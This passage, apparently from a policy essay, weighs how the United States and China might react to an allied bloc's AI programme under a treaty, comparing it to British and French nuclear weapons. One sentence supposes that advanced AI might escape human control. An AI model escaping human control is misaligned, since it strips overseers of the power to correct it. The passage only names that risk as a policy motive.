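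The superpowers' response would depend on what they wanted from the treaty. If both feared that any sufficiently advanced AI might escape human control, they would care little who built it and would share an interest in stopping the bloc. In that case the British and French precedent would be a poor guide, because Washington wanted those countries to keep their weapons. But if the United States and China mainly feared each other, Washington might welcome a strong allied programme, and Beijing would have the same reason Moscow had to ask for an allowance to offset it.
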